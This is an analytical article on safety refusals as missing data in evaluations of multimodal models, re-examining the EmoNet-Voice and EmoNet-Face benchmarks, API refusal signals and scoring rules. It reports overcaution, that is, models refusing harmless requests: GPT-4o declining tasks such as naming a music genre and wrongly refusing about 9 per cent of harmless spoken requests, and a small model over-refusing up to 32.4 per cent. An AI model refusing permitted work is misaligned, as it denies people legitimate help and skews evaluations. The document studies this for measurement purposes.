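# Safety refusals as missing data in evaluations of commercial multimodal models

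## What a refusal is and why it leaves a gap in the results

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images, audio or video as well as text. Companies sell access to them, and researchers evaluate them by sending a large set of test items and scoring the replies. When the material is sensitive, some replies contain nothing to score. For example, a researcher might ask a model to rate from 0 to 10 how drunk the speaker in a ten-second recording sounds, and get no rating. *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) has no intoxication score for two of the commercial systems in its speech benchmark.

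The missing rating is evidence of what the system will do with such a request, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognize drunken speech, which is usually what the researcher wanted to know. Researchers run a capability evaluation to measure ability, which is what a model can do when it attempts a task. In a refusal, the model declines on grounds of safety or policy to do what the user asked. This bears on willingness, which is whether the model's training leads it to attempt the task. In a filter block, separate software around the model stops the request or the answer. This bears on permission, which is whether the company's rules, and the software that enforces them, let the request in and the answer out.

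A block can have little to do with a model's ability. *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists requests that could help develop competing AI models among those the company's filters block, because its commercial terms restrict such work. This kind of block does not indicate that Claude would do the work badly. Anthropic also sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a stronger model may face more blocks than a weaker one. An evaluator who counted blocks as failures could then rank the weaker model higher.

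### Where an answer can go missing

Developers train models to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes how a small Brazilian project did this. The project took a Portuguese text model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,539 examples of refusing harmful requests, 280 examples of helping with harmless ones and 1,700 examples of general material. The model refused roughly 1 to 3 per cent of 218 harmful test requests before this training and 97.2 per cent afterwards. Its willingness to help with such requests changed far more than its measured ability. Its average score on four classification tasks was 45.0 before and 45.1 after, while its score for following precise formatting instructions fell from 27.8 to 22.2 per cent.

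The recipe also affected over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Menezes and colleagues varied only the share of general material in the mix. The model wrongly refused 32.4 per cent of 34 test requests when that share was 10 per cent, and 5.9 per cent when it was 50 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 34 requests, and large commercial models go through far more elaborate training. Still, two equally able models could refuse at very different rates.

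A filter such as a classifier, a program that sorts content by policy area, can also stop a request before the model produces anything or cut a reply off partway. Companies report this to the evaluator in different ways. An evaluation pipeline is the software that sends the items to the company's servers, reads the replies and computes the scores. Each reply comes with a status code (200 means success, and codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request) and usually a field giving the reason the output stopped. The table draws on Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and *Stop reasons and fallback*, and on the response reference for programmers published by OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models.

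| Event | What Anthropic returns | What OpenAI returns |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Ordinary text | A content item of type "refusal" with the model's explanation |
| A filter stops the output | Status 200 with stop reason "refusal" | An incomplete response with reason "content_filter" |
| The reply hits its length limit | Stop reason "max_tokens" | An incomplete response with reason "max_output_tokens" |

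Anthropic uses the label "refusal" for blocks by a filter, while OpenAI uses it for refusals by the model itself. An evaluator who counted that label in both companies' replies and compared the totals would be comparing different events.

Anthropic's filter blocks are easy to overlook because they are returned as successful responses. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss them, and that a blocked request in a large batch comes back as a "succeeded" result. In the company's example of a block before any output, the content is empty and the count of output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) is zero. A block partway through leaves partial text, which Anthropic advises discarding, since a pipeline that kept it would score an unfinished sentence as the model's answer. Only input that fails a validity or copyright check produces an error code (400).

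Refusals in ordinary text cause a different problem, because the pipeline has to recognise them from their wording. If the model replies that it cannot rate intoxication on a scale from 0 to 10, a pipeline that takes the first number in the reply will record a 0, meaning sober. The results then contain a rating the model never gave, and a count of missing values will not include the refusal.

An empty response may come from a filter block, but it can also have causes that involve no safety decision. Anthropic describes empty replies with the stop reason "end_turn", which normally marks a finished answer. These typically occur when the model ends its turn after using a tool. *Responses API* (2026), a programmer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that some reasoning models used their whole token limit on reasoning and returned no visible message. An evaluator who counts every empty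 response as a refusal will overstate how often the model refuses.

Sometimes the model replies but the pipeline cannot read the reply. Evaluators often require a fixed format, such as a list of named fields with a number in each. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide to the feature that enforces such formats, a reply may not match the format if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit. OpenAI lists being able to detect refusals by program as a benefit of the feature, but a pipeline that doesn't use this ability counts refusals and truncated replies together as formatting errors.

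The last kind of loss involves no decision about the item. Some commercial services return scores only for a fixed list of labels, and a test may ask about something outside that list. This appears to be the case for Hume Voice, one of the two systems without an intoxication score. In the table Schuhmann and colleagues used to match its labels to their own categories, no label corresponds to intoxication. All these outcomes are non-answers, a term for any missing usable answer, whatever the cause. They look the same in a table of results because each appears as a blank cell.

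Some refusals leave no blank in the results, because Anthropic's customers can turn on a fallback that sends a blocked request to another Claude model and returns that model's answer. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, but a pipeline that ignores the name will attribute the answer to the model under test. In longer conversations, Anthropic may send later requests straight to the substitute for about an hour, and those replies no longer contain the content block that marks a handoff. Leaving the fallback off and recording the gap is safer for a capability evaluation.

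### Three classes of missing data

How much a gap harms the results depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians sort missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the item, the answer or anything else under study. Refusals would meet this definition if, for example, a faulty filter blocked one request in fifty regardless of what the request contained. The remaining answers would then be a fair sample of the whole test, and the evaluator would lose only some precision.

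Data are confusingly called *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose a model declines a third of the clips labelled as sexual and almost none of those labelled as angry, but within each label declines clips regardless of how it would have rated them. The raw average then gives too much weight to the angry clips. The evaluator can correct this by giving the answered sexual clips more weight, but not if the model declined every clip in that category.

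Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Suppose that, among the clips labelled as intoxicated, the model declines to rate those in which it detects heavy slurring and rates the others. The missing ratings are then mostly ones that would have been high, and they are missing for that reason. Weighting the remaining ratings by label cannot correct for this. These refusals also hide successes, since the model had to detect the drunkenness to decline. A refusal triggered by the word "drunk" in the written question would not show that the model had detected anything, because the recording might have played no part in it.

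Researchers do not agree on which category of missing data refusals belong to, and one paper puts them in two. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested a statistical method on simulated tables of right and wrong answers with some entries removed. They listed slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as typical causes of data missing "completely at random", reasoning that all of these are external failures. To simulate this category, they removed up to 80 per cent of entries by chance. Their examples of data missing "not at random" include test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. To simulate that category, they picked some items by chance and deleted every wrong answer to them.

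If 40 per cent of models answer an item correctly, simulating refusals by deleting answers at random leaves its success rate at about 40 per cent, while deleting the wrong answers raises it to 100. Neither simulation looks much like a real refusal. A filter that stops a request before any output can't check whether the answer would have been wrong, so it should remove right answers too. But deleting wrong answers at least makes the loss depend on the item, which the evidence supports.

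Refusals depend on content because developers design them to. Anthropic sorts its filter blocks into named policy areas, including cyber harm and biological harm, and a general category for the rest of its usage policy. Mistaken blocks also depend on content, since harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category and useful life-science research can trigger the biological one. As of September 2026, Anthropic reported low volumes of these false positives for three of its five categories, but not for the cyber category or the general one, which would presumably cover sexual scenes or drunkenness.

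A second reason to doubt that refusals are accidents is that they tend to repeat. A request that fails because of a rate limit will usually go through later, but according to Anthropic, a blocked request sent again to the same model is usually refused again.

The evaluator's instructions can also cause missing results. Many test prompts ask a model to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Anthropic has a category for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and common examples include asking for a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field in a structured reply. Such a block depends on how the evaluator phrased the task, so it could affect a clip of someone laughing as easily as one of someone drunk.

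A simple check is to compare refusal rates across categories. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the answers are not missing completely at random. To tell whether they are missing at random or missing not at random, an evaluator needs some knowledge of the missing answers, which can't be obtained from the answered items alone.

### Coverage and two ways to score

Coverage is the share of test items for which the model gave a usable answer. The answered-only score covers just those items. The refusal-as-wrong score covers all items and counts every non-answer as incorrect. If a model answers 80 of 100 clips and gets 60 right:

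coverage = 80/100 = 80%; answered-only score = 60/80 = 75%; refusal-as-wrong score = 60/100 = 60%.

Now suppose a second model answers all 100 clips and gets 68 right. It scores lower than the first model if only answered clips count, and higher if refusals count as wrong, so the ranking depends on how the evaluator treats the first model's 20 refusals. An evaluator who reads 75 per cent as the first model's score on the whole test assumes that it would have done equally well on the clips it declined. That would be reasonable if the answers were missing completely at random, but they seldom are. The 60 per cent score treats unwillingness as inability, but it does give a lower bound. The model would have scored 80 per cent if all the missing answers had been right. Where researchers report a correlation between the model's ratings and human ones, refusals provide no rating to include, so the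 result covers only answered clips whether or not the researchers intended that.

### Refusal and uncertainty

A model may also decline to answer because it cannot work out the answer. This is called abstention, and it can be worded exactly like a refusal. For example, "I can't tell whether this speaker is drunk" could result from a failure to detect anything in the voice or from a policy against judging people. Abstention is evidence about ability, at least if the model abstains mainly on items it would get wrong, so counting it as a failure to answer correctly is defensible in a capability evaluation. Dropping abstentions would inflate the score of a model that attempts only the easy items. A safety refusal offers no comparable evidence about ability, so scoring it as zero may be quite wrong.

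Training a model to refuse is also different from training it to admit doubt. Menezes and colleagues asked an early version of their model four factual questions, with an instruction to state clearly when it was unsure of names, dates or numbers. It never abstained. Asked when the football club Flamengo was founded, it replaced one wrong date, 1924, with another, 26 April 1985. The test was tiny and came before the safety training, so the finished model might behave differently. But the model later learned to refuse from examples of harmful requests, not from factual questions like these.

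## Recognising emotion in speech: the EmoNet-Voice results

In the speech benchmark EmoNet-Voice, two commercial systems have no score for intoxication. Schuhmann and colleagues reported refusal rates of 27.59 per cent for GPT-4o Audio, an OpenAI model, and 39.16 per cent for Hume Voice, a service that specialises in vocal emotion. They described the gaps in the two systems' results as nearly identical and took this as a sign of shared safety constraints, which would mean that two unrelated companies have made the same human states hard to study.

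Most of GPT-4o Audio's gaps look like a fault in the evaluation pipeline, and most of Hume's follow from the list of emotions it can report. The paper's own tables fit these explanations better than the one the paper gives.

### How the benchmark works

An OpenAI audio model generated all 12,600 clips using 11 synthetic voices in English, German, Spanish and French. The clips last about ten seconds on average. The prompt told the model to act as an actor auditioning for a film and gave it a text meant to evoke one emotion. Synthetic speech allowed Schuhmann and colleagues to include states that are hard to record ethically, such as shame and sexual desire. The 40 categories, which include Sexual Lust and Intoxication/Altered States of Consciousness, come from the taxonomy for facial expressions used in *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025).

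In this design, an OpenAI model acted drunk and sexually aroused. It may also have refused some performances, which would then be missing from the test clips, so the sexual material could be milder than in real recordings.

Six people with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology rated the clips. For each clip, they scored only one target emotion, as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). Two raters scored each clip, and a third did too if both detected the emotion. A random selection of clips got extra ratings. The 40 emotion categories and two additional labels, authenticity and arousal, have 300 clips each, for a total of 12,600.

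The raters often disagreed. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.14 overall, 0.19 for intoxication and 0.15 for sexual lust. Schuhmann and colleagues see this disagreement as natural for such fine distinctions between emotions, but it still makes the human ratings a noisy standard for judging a model.

EmoNet-Voice tests seven systems: GPT-4o Audio and GPT-4o Mini Audio from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Hume Voice, and two sizes of its own model, EmpathicInsight-Voice. For each category, it computes a Spearman correlation, which compares a system's ranking of the clips with the ranking from human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

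Some cells in the resulting table contain "NaN" ("not a number"), which a program returns when it cannot compute a value. This happens when a system gave no ratings, but also when it gave every clip the same rating, because identical ratings have no order to compare. A NaN therefore doesn't establish that the system refused anything.

Based on their refusal rates, GPT-4o Audio refused about 3,476 of the 12,600 clips, Hume Voice about 4,934, and GPT-4o Mini Audio about 285 (2.26 per cent). Neither Gemini model refused more than one.

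### Which categories are missing

GPT-4o Audio has no score for seven categories. Hume Voice has none for 15, including those seven. For each of the 15, the table gives the correlations of the two OpenAI models and the Hume labels that Schuhmann and colleagues matched to the category.

| Category with no Hume score | GPT-4o Audio | GPT-4o Mini Audio | Matching Hume label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astonishment/Surprise | none | 0.487 | Surprise (positive), Surprise (negative) |
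| Fatigue/Exhaustion | none | 0.221 | Tiredness |
| Pleasure/Ecstasy | none | 0.364 | Satisfaction |
| Hope/Enthusiasm/Optimism | none | 0.250 | none listed |
| Intoxication/Altered States of Consciousness | none | 0.198 | none listed |
| Malevolence/Malice | none | 0.345 | none listed |
| Thankfulness/Gratitude | none | 0.297 | none listed |
| Infatuation | 0.317 | 0.315 | Romance |
| Sexual Lust | 0.279 | 0.203 | Desire |
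| Bitterness | 0.324 | 0.330 | none listed |
| Emotional Numbness | 0.092 | 0.139 | none listed |
| Helplessness | 0.375 | 0.347 | none listed |
| Impatience and Irritability | 0.471 | 0.455 | none listed |
| Sourness | 0.180 | 0.158 | none listed |
| Teasing | 0.636 | 0.569 | none listed |

"Nearly identical" is a generous description, since Hume lacks more than twice as many categories. The overlap is still far too large to be a coincidence. If Hume's 15 gaps had fallen on the 40 categories at random, the chance of their covering all seven of GPT-4o Audio's would be

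(15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 1/2,900.

So something probably links the two sets of gaps. It could be a safety rule that both companies follow, but the same researchers also handled both sets of results.

A safety rule does not easily explain which categories lack scores. There is no obvious reason to stop a model from rating gratitude, hope, surprise or tiredness, and GPT-4o Audio has a score for Sexual Lust, the category a safety rule would be most likely to block. *VOICENET* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by many of the same researchers, lists intoxication, sexual lust, malevolence, pain and shame as sensitive categories in its ethics statement. GPT-4o Audio has scores for three of those five.

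The way the researchers queried the model is also evidence against a refusal. According to the paper's summary of the data, GPT-4o Audio rated each clip on all 40 emotions at once. If the request was the same each time, it included the words "sexual lust" and "intoxication" for every clip, including the thousands the model rated. A refusal confined to certain categories would then have to be caused by the sound of the clips. The model would have had to refuse all 300 performances of gratitude because of how they sounded, while accepting at least some of lust.

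GPT-4o Mini Audio has a score in every category, which makes a company-wide ban on these subjects unlikely. The larger model could still be restricted, because two models from one company can have different safety training. Both Gemini models also have a score in every category. Schuhmann and colleagues write that many commercial models often completely refuse to assess intoxication, but three of the five they tested have a score for it.

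OpenAI's policy bars inferring emotion from a person's voice, according to *The Model Hears You* (2025), a paper on how companies should deploy audio models. But a model that applied such a rule strictly would decline all 40 categories, so the rule would not explain why a model declined to rate hope but rated anger.

### A slash in the name

The best evidence of what happened is an appendix note in which Schuhmann and colleagues write that GPT-4o Audio was unable to process 2,100 clips, for example returning an empty response. Seven categories of 300 clips make exactly 2,100, so the simplest reading is that the model returned nothing usable for any clip in the seven categories and at least something for every clip in the others. Safety refusals seldom divide so cleanly by category, since a model that refuses a subject will usually still answer some mild examples.

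In the paper's list of the taxonomy, these seven categories are also the only ones of the 40 whose names contain a slash.

A slash in a category name can easily break a program, because file paths and web addresses use slashes to separate folders. If a pipeline built file names from category names, a clip labelled "Thankfulness/Gratitude" could have ended up as a file called "Gratitude" in a folder called "Thankfulness". A program looking for the clip under its full name would not find it, and might send the model an empty file or nothing at all. The researchers would then see an empty response.

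The table of rater agreement also suggests a problem with these names. It cuts off all seven at the slash, listing them as Astonishment, Fatigue, Hope, Intoxication, Malevolence, Pleasure and Thankfulness. The data probably held two versions of these names at some stage. Shortening by hand to save space is a less likely explanation, because the same table prints "Impatience and Irritability" in full.

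GPT-4o Audio has a score (0.361) for "Jealousy & Envy", which is spelled with an ampersand in the taxonomy but with a slash in both the correlation and rater agreement tables. The slash explanation therefore works only if the pipeline used the taxonomy's spelling. The agreement table gives some support to this, because it prints "Jealousy / Envy" in full but cuts the other seven names short. A name that originally had an ampersand would have escaped whatever cut the others.

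The chance of picking exactly these seven of the 40 categories at random is about 1 in 18.6 million. That figure overstates the case, because a reader who searches a list of names for a pattern could find many different ones. But punctuation is a common cause of software faults, and the count of 2,100 clips supports the same conclusion without relying on the names.

A stronger objection is that GPT-4o Mini Audio and the Gemini models have scores for all seven categories, so if the slash broke the pipeline, it did so only for some systems. The researchers may have run the systems with different scripts, or noticed the fault and repeated only some of the runs, but the paper confirms neither.

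The processing fault is therefore still an inference from the published tables. The raw replies and request log for a few of the gratitude clips would probably settle it. If the replies decline the task, the model refused. If the log has no requests for those clips, or has requests without audio, the pipeline failed. An empty reply to a properly sent clip would not show which happened, and the next step would be to resend the clip under a file name without a slash.

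### Why Hume Voice has more gaps

Hume Voice scores only a fixed list of 46 emotions, and Schuhmann and colleagues could match 29 of them to their taxonomy. When a Hume label fitted several categories, they used it for only one, which left out some similar categories. Ten of the 15 missing categories, including Teasing, Helplessness and Intoxication, have no Hume label listed for them.

The missing labels also explain part of the overlap with GPT-4o Audio. Of the seven emotions for which both models lack results, four (hope, intoxication, malevolence and gratitude) are missing from Hume's results because Hume has no labels for them.

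The other five gaps need a different explanation, because the researchers did match a Hume label to each of those categories. Three of the five are Astonishment/Surprise, Fatigue/Exhaustion and Pleasure/Ecstasy, the only categories with a slash in their names that had a matching Hume label. If the five gaps had fallen at random among the 30 categories with a matching label, they would have included all three of these about once in 400 times.

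The slash could also explain the missing scores here, though in a slightly different way. The matching table shortens the names of the three categories, pairing Tiredness with "Fatigue", for example, and Satisfaction with "Pleasure". If Hume's scores were stored under "Fatigue", a program that looked for them under "Fatigue/Exhaustion" would find none. The table gives "Jealousy & Envy" in full, and Hume has a score for that category (0.264). The researchers may have shortened the names only for printing, in which case this explanation fails.

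The remaining two categories without a Hume score are Sexual Lust and Infatuation, although neither name has a slash and both match the taxonomy exactly. These gaps are the best candidates for a safety restriction in the results, because they are the two most sexual or romantic items with a Hume label. They could also have an ordinary cause. For example, the labels Desire and Romance might have been absent from Hume's output, or might have had the same value for every clip. Whatever the cause, the gaps cannot support a claim about constraints shared with GPT-4o Audio, which rated both categories.

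Hume Voice also accepted no more than five seconds of audio, about half the length of an average clip. This limit seems to explain few of the missing answers. The 15 missing categories make up 4,500 clips. Adding the 300 clips rated for authenticity, for which the matching table also lists no Hume label, gives 4,800, or 38.1 per cent of the benchmark. That leaves only about 134 clips of the reported 39.16 per cent unexplained. The researchers must therefore have obtained scores for most of the long clips, presumably by cutting or splitting them. Hume's scores for many performances may be based on a fragment, while the other systems and the human raters were given the whole clip. This would affect Hume's measured accuracy but would not show up as missing answers.

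### The refusals that may be real

The 2,100 unprocessed clips are 16.7 per cent of the benchmark, which leaves much of GPT-4o Audio's published rate of 27.59 per cent unexplained. If that rate is a share of all 12,600 clips, about 1,376 more clips had no usable rating. Those clips are 13.1 per cent of the 10,500 the model processed, several times the rate for GPT-4o Mini Audio.

Some of these may well be safety refusals. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o on a large set of audio tasks. On some tasks the model gave almost no correct answers, although weaker systems did well. The researchers read the replies and found repeated apologies such as "Sorry, I'm not able to perform such task". The model even declined to name the genre of a piece of music. The researchers then measured refusals by searching for set phrases and by using another language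 model to judge each reply, and reported both rates.

*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* also reports that OpenAI trained the model to decline content including explicit erotic material and depictions of violence. For questions about certain sensitive traits of a speaker, the model was trained to hedge its answers instead of refusing. Under rules like these, the model would be especially likely to refuse performances of lust but would accept performances of gratitude.

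In OpenAI's own tests, the model also declined harmless requests. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI turned written safety tests into speech and found that the model complied properly with 91 per cent of the harmless requests, so it wrongly refused about 9 per cent. Those were spoken requests, not clips to rate, so the figure can't predict behaviour on EmoNet-Voice, but a refusal rate of around 13 per cent on emotional recordings would not be surprising for this model.

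The effect of the refusals on the benchmark depends on which categories the 1,376 clips belong to, and Schuhmann and colleagues do not report refusals by category. Their table gives a correlation whenever the model rated enough clips to compute one, so the score of 0.279 for Sexual Lust could be based on all 300 clips or on a few dozen of the mildest. The researchers focus on the seven blank cells, but the refusals that bear on their claim about safety are more likely to be in categories that have a score.

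The remainder may also have arisen because the researchers counted replies they could not read, or calculated the rate over individual ratings instead of clips. The caption to the paper's main results table defines a refusal as a model declining to give an assessment, while the appendix refers to clips the model could not process. The published rate seems to include both, although only the first is a refusal.

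### What the gaps do to the ranking

Schuhmann and colleagues rank their own models first, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind and the other commercial systems well below. Each system's result is an answered-only score, and the systems did not answer the same clips. As one check on the ranking, the table averages the published correlations over categories that the systems have in common, using the 25 with scores from all seven systems, the 33 with scores from GPT-4o Audio, and the full 40.

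| System | 25 categories | 33 categories | 40 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpathicInsight-Voice Large | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| EmpathicInsight-Voice Small | 0.425 | 0.423 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.414 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.348 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.338 | 0.337 | – |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio | 0.334 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Hume Voice | 0.273 | – | – |

The order is the same in every column, so the gaps did not create the ranking. They do make GPT-4o Audio look slightly better, because its average leaves out the seven slashed categories, and all three of the other commercial models with complete results did worse on those than on the other 33. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, averaged 0.307 on the seven and 0.357 on the rest.

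GPT-4o Audio's rank would probably have stayed the same if the seven missing categories had been scored. It would have to average 0.274 on them to fall level with GPT-4o Mini Audio over all 40 categories, and the smaller model averaged 0.309 on those seven. To match Gemini 2.0 Flash, it would need 0.402, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved. However, its lead over the smaller model is too small to mean much. With only 300 clips in a category, chance alone can shift a single correlation by about 0.11 in either direction.

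This reasoning assumes that the other models' results indicate what GPT-4o Audio would have scored. That is fair if a pipeline fault removed the categories, because a slash in a category's name is unrelated to how well the model recognises gratitude. The assumption would be less safe if the model had refused the clips because of something in the audio.

An evaluator who wanted to assume nothing about the missing answers could compute worst-case bounds by scoring them all as wrong, then all as right. For a correlation, this means entering −1 and then 1 in each empty cell. GPT-4o Audio's average over 40 categories would then lie between 0.10 and 0.45. Every other complete average falls inside that range, so the bounds can't rank GPT-4o Audio against those models.

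Missing categories probably don't explain Hume Voice's last place. To tie with GPT-4o Mini Audio, it would need to average 0.415 on the 15 categories it lacks, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.398. But Hume may have processed only half of each clip, and the researchers compared its output with categories it was not designed for. Its rank describes how the service performed in this set-up and is weak evidence of how well it recognises emotion.

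The seven categories matter more at the top of the table, where they account for a good part of EmpathicInsight-Voice Large's narrow lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead is 0.012 on the other 33 categories and about 0.02 on all 40. The largest difference is on intoxication, where the researchers' models score about 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.24. Both have complete data, so refusals don't affect this comparison. However, Schuhmann and colleagues trained their models on the large synthetic corpus from which they drew the test clips, and familiarity with those voices may have helped.

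The gaps also distort the paper's ranking of emotions by difficulty, because each emotion's average covers only the systems that have a score for it, and Hume's scores are usually low. Teasing ranks as the easiest emotion, at 0.617, and embarrassment is second, at 0.585. But Hume has no score for teasing, and without Hume, embarrassment rises to 0.614, almost level with teasing. The effect on distress is larger. Distress averages 0.327, just below intoxication at 0.336, but its average includes a Hume score of −0.138, while Hume has no score for intoxication. Without Hume, distress rises to 0.405. The difference in coverage makes the two emotions look about equally hard to recognise in the published averages.

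### The smaller benchmark and VoiceNet

The figure of 300 clips per category applies to the 2025 version of EmoNet-Voice. *DO THEY SEE WHAT WE SEE?*, an announcement by LAION, the German non-profit that led the project, reports 4,692 voice samples on which the experts agreed strongly. A January 2026 revision of the paper uses a set of about that size. Since 4,692 does not divide evenly among 40 or 42 labels, the categories can no longer be equal in size.

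Selecting clips by human agreement does not fill GPT-4o Audio's gaps, because if the model has no ratings for any of the original gratitude clips, it has none for a subset of them. Only a new run could supply those ratings. It would also be a good test of the slash explanation, particularly if it used the same December 2024 version of the model.

VoiceNet, the 2026 successor, uses recordings of real people and tests whether a given emotion is present in a clip, with 7,988 pairs of clip and emotion. All 11 systems that Schuhmann and colleagues tested on it are embedding models, which convert the clip and a written description into two lists of numbers. The evaluator then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This calculation gives a result for any clip and description, so refusals cannot occur. The researchers left out models that generate replies, such as GPT-4o Audio,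 saying that these need a different scoring method. VoiceNet therefore provides no new evidence on refusals and no method for handling them.

It does lack some human ratings, and the researchers are more explicit about this than they were about missing data in 2025. Four of the 7,988 pairs lack the full three expert ratings. Schuhmann and colleagues excluded those four from the agreement statistics but kept them in the released data. They computed the main results on the 7,986 pairs with at least two ratings and also reported scores for the full set. Readers can therefore check that the incomplete pairs made no difference, but they can't do the same for the clips missing from EmoNet-Voice.

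They also ran ten of the 11 systems on all 12,600 of the older clips, asking each to pick the right emotion out of 40. The best was correct 16.7 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. None of these systems could skip the clips of gratitude or drunkenness, so their scores don't have gaps like GPT-4o Audio's.

On real speech, Sexual Lust was among the hardest categories for all 11 systems, and none reached a correlation above 0.29. GPT-4o Audio's 0.279 came from synthetic clips and a different method, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But systems that cannot refuse also do poorly on this category, so a low score on it is not evidence of refusal.

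## Recognising emotion in faces: refusals that depend on how the request is made

EmoNet-Face covers the same 40 emotions as EmoNet-Voice, but in portraits instead of speech. Schuhmann and colleagues tested general-purpose models with two versions of the request, and several models answered one version but failed on the other. Both versions used the same faces and emotions, so the subject matter alone can't explain the failures.

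The test set has 2,500 portraits from the image generators Midjourney and Flux. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (strongest). The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of experts averaged only 0.20, so even a model as good as an expert would have a low score.

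*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the benchmark, describes the two prompts. The "zero-shot" prompt contained instructions but no examples. It required ratings for exactly 25 emotions, leaving out any the model would rate 0. If a reply had a different number of emotions or included a zero, the pipeline discarded it and retried, up to 20 times. The "multi-shot" prompt included worked examples and set no fixed number. It called for a rating and a justification for each of the 40 emotions and for four further dimensions, including arousal and emotional vulnerability.

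### What each model returned

The table combines the benchmark's list of failures with its scores. Each number is the model's average agreement with the experts across all 40 emotions.

| Model | Zero-shot prompt | Multi-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.162 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | empty response | 0.171 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | empty response | 0.000 |
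| GPT-4o | −0.002 | rejection |
| Nova Pro | −0.003 | unreadable output |
| Pixtral Large | 0.000 | unreadable output |
| Qwen Plus | 0.002 | unreadable output |

The published score table labels Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.171 as zero-shot, which contradicts the list of failures. The label is probably wrong, because Hallmen and colleagues found that this run returned 4.8 emotions per portrait, much like the multi-shot runs (4.2 to 4.9), while most zero-shot runs returned 25.

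GPT-4o's rejection of the multi-shot prompt is the only failure that Schuhmann and colleagues recorded as a refusal. The model rated the same faces for emotion under the zero-shot prompt, so something in the multi-shot prompt must have triggered the refusal. The two prompts differ in their examples, justifications, extra dimensions and output format, and an evaluator would have to change these one at a time to find the cause.

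The empty responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret because they could be filter blocks, but the pipeline's own check might also have produced them. Both models named about five emotions per portrait under the other prompt. If they did the same under the zero-shot prompt, the pipeline would have discarded all 20 attempts, leaving nothing to score. However, the check was not fully reliable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's zero-shot results average 19.5 emotions per portrait.

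### One mark for every failure

Schuhmann and colleagues use the same cross in their list of failures for refusals and for output the pipeline could not read. They give one cause per model in a short comment but report no counts, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4o rejected all 2,500 portraits or the researchers gave up after the first few.

The cause of a missing rating determines what an evaluator can recover. An unreadable reply may contain every rating the evaluator wanted. Schuhmann and colleagues give mismatched labels as an example of unreadable output, and such mismatches are easy to produce, since their own paper uses both "Hope/Optimism" and "Hope/Enthusiasm/Optimism" for one category. A more tolerant parser might recover the ratings from these replies without another run. A refusal contains no ratings, so the evaluator has to change the request or report the gap.

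Gemini 2.5 Pro also lacks ratings for 653 portraits because the model version was discontinued after it had rated 1,847 (73.9 per cent). If the portraits were in random order, these ratings are missing completely at random.

Schuhmann and colleagues scored every failure as zero agreement, "reflecting a complete inability to perform the task". They added this explanation in the final version of the paper, having stated no scoring rule in the May 2025 version. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear counterexample to this explanation. It failed with one prompt, but with the other it agreed with the experts better than two of the eight human raters agreed with their colleagues.

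The rule creates a different problem for GPT-4o, which scores zero on the prompt it refused and very close to zero on the prompt it answered. The scores therefore barely distinguish a refusal from a poor attempt.

### Refusals inside a successful reply

Both prompts asked about many emotions at once, so a model that refused to rate one of them could withhold all the ratings or omit only that one. The pipeline fills in a missing emotion as 0, so a model that never rated sexual lust would appear to have rated it as absent from every face.

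Something like this may have happened when Schuhmann and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a much larger set of portraits for training. They asked for the five most obvious emotions in each image and found that infatuation, embarrassment and sexual lust received disproportionately few ratings above zero. They then generated new portraits meant to show the underrepresented emotions and told Gemini 2.0 Flash which emotion an image might contain. With this hint, the model rated the emotion above zero in about half of the images.

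That is weak evidence of reluctance, because the researchers changed the images, the model and the prompt together. The emotions may have been rare in the first set of images, or rarely among the five most obvious. But a table of ratings would look the same if the model had been avoiding them.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

Hallmen and colleagues attribute most of the chance-level scores to the requirement that models report 25 emotions. The experts marked about eight per portrait. A model that detects three has to make up the other 22, which the benchmark then compares with the experts' ratings, mostly zeros. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.432 with the multi-shot prompt.

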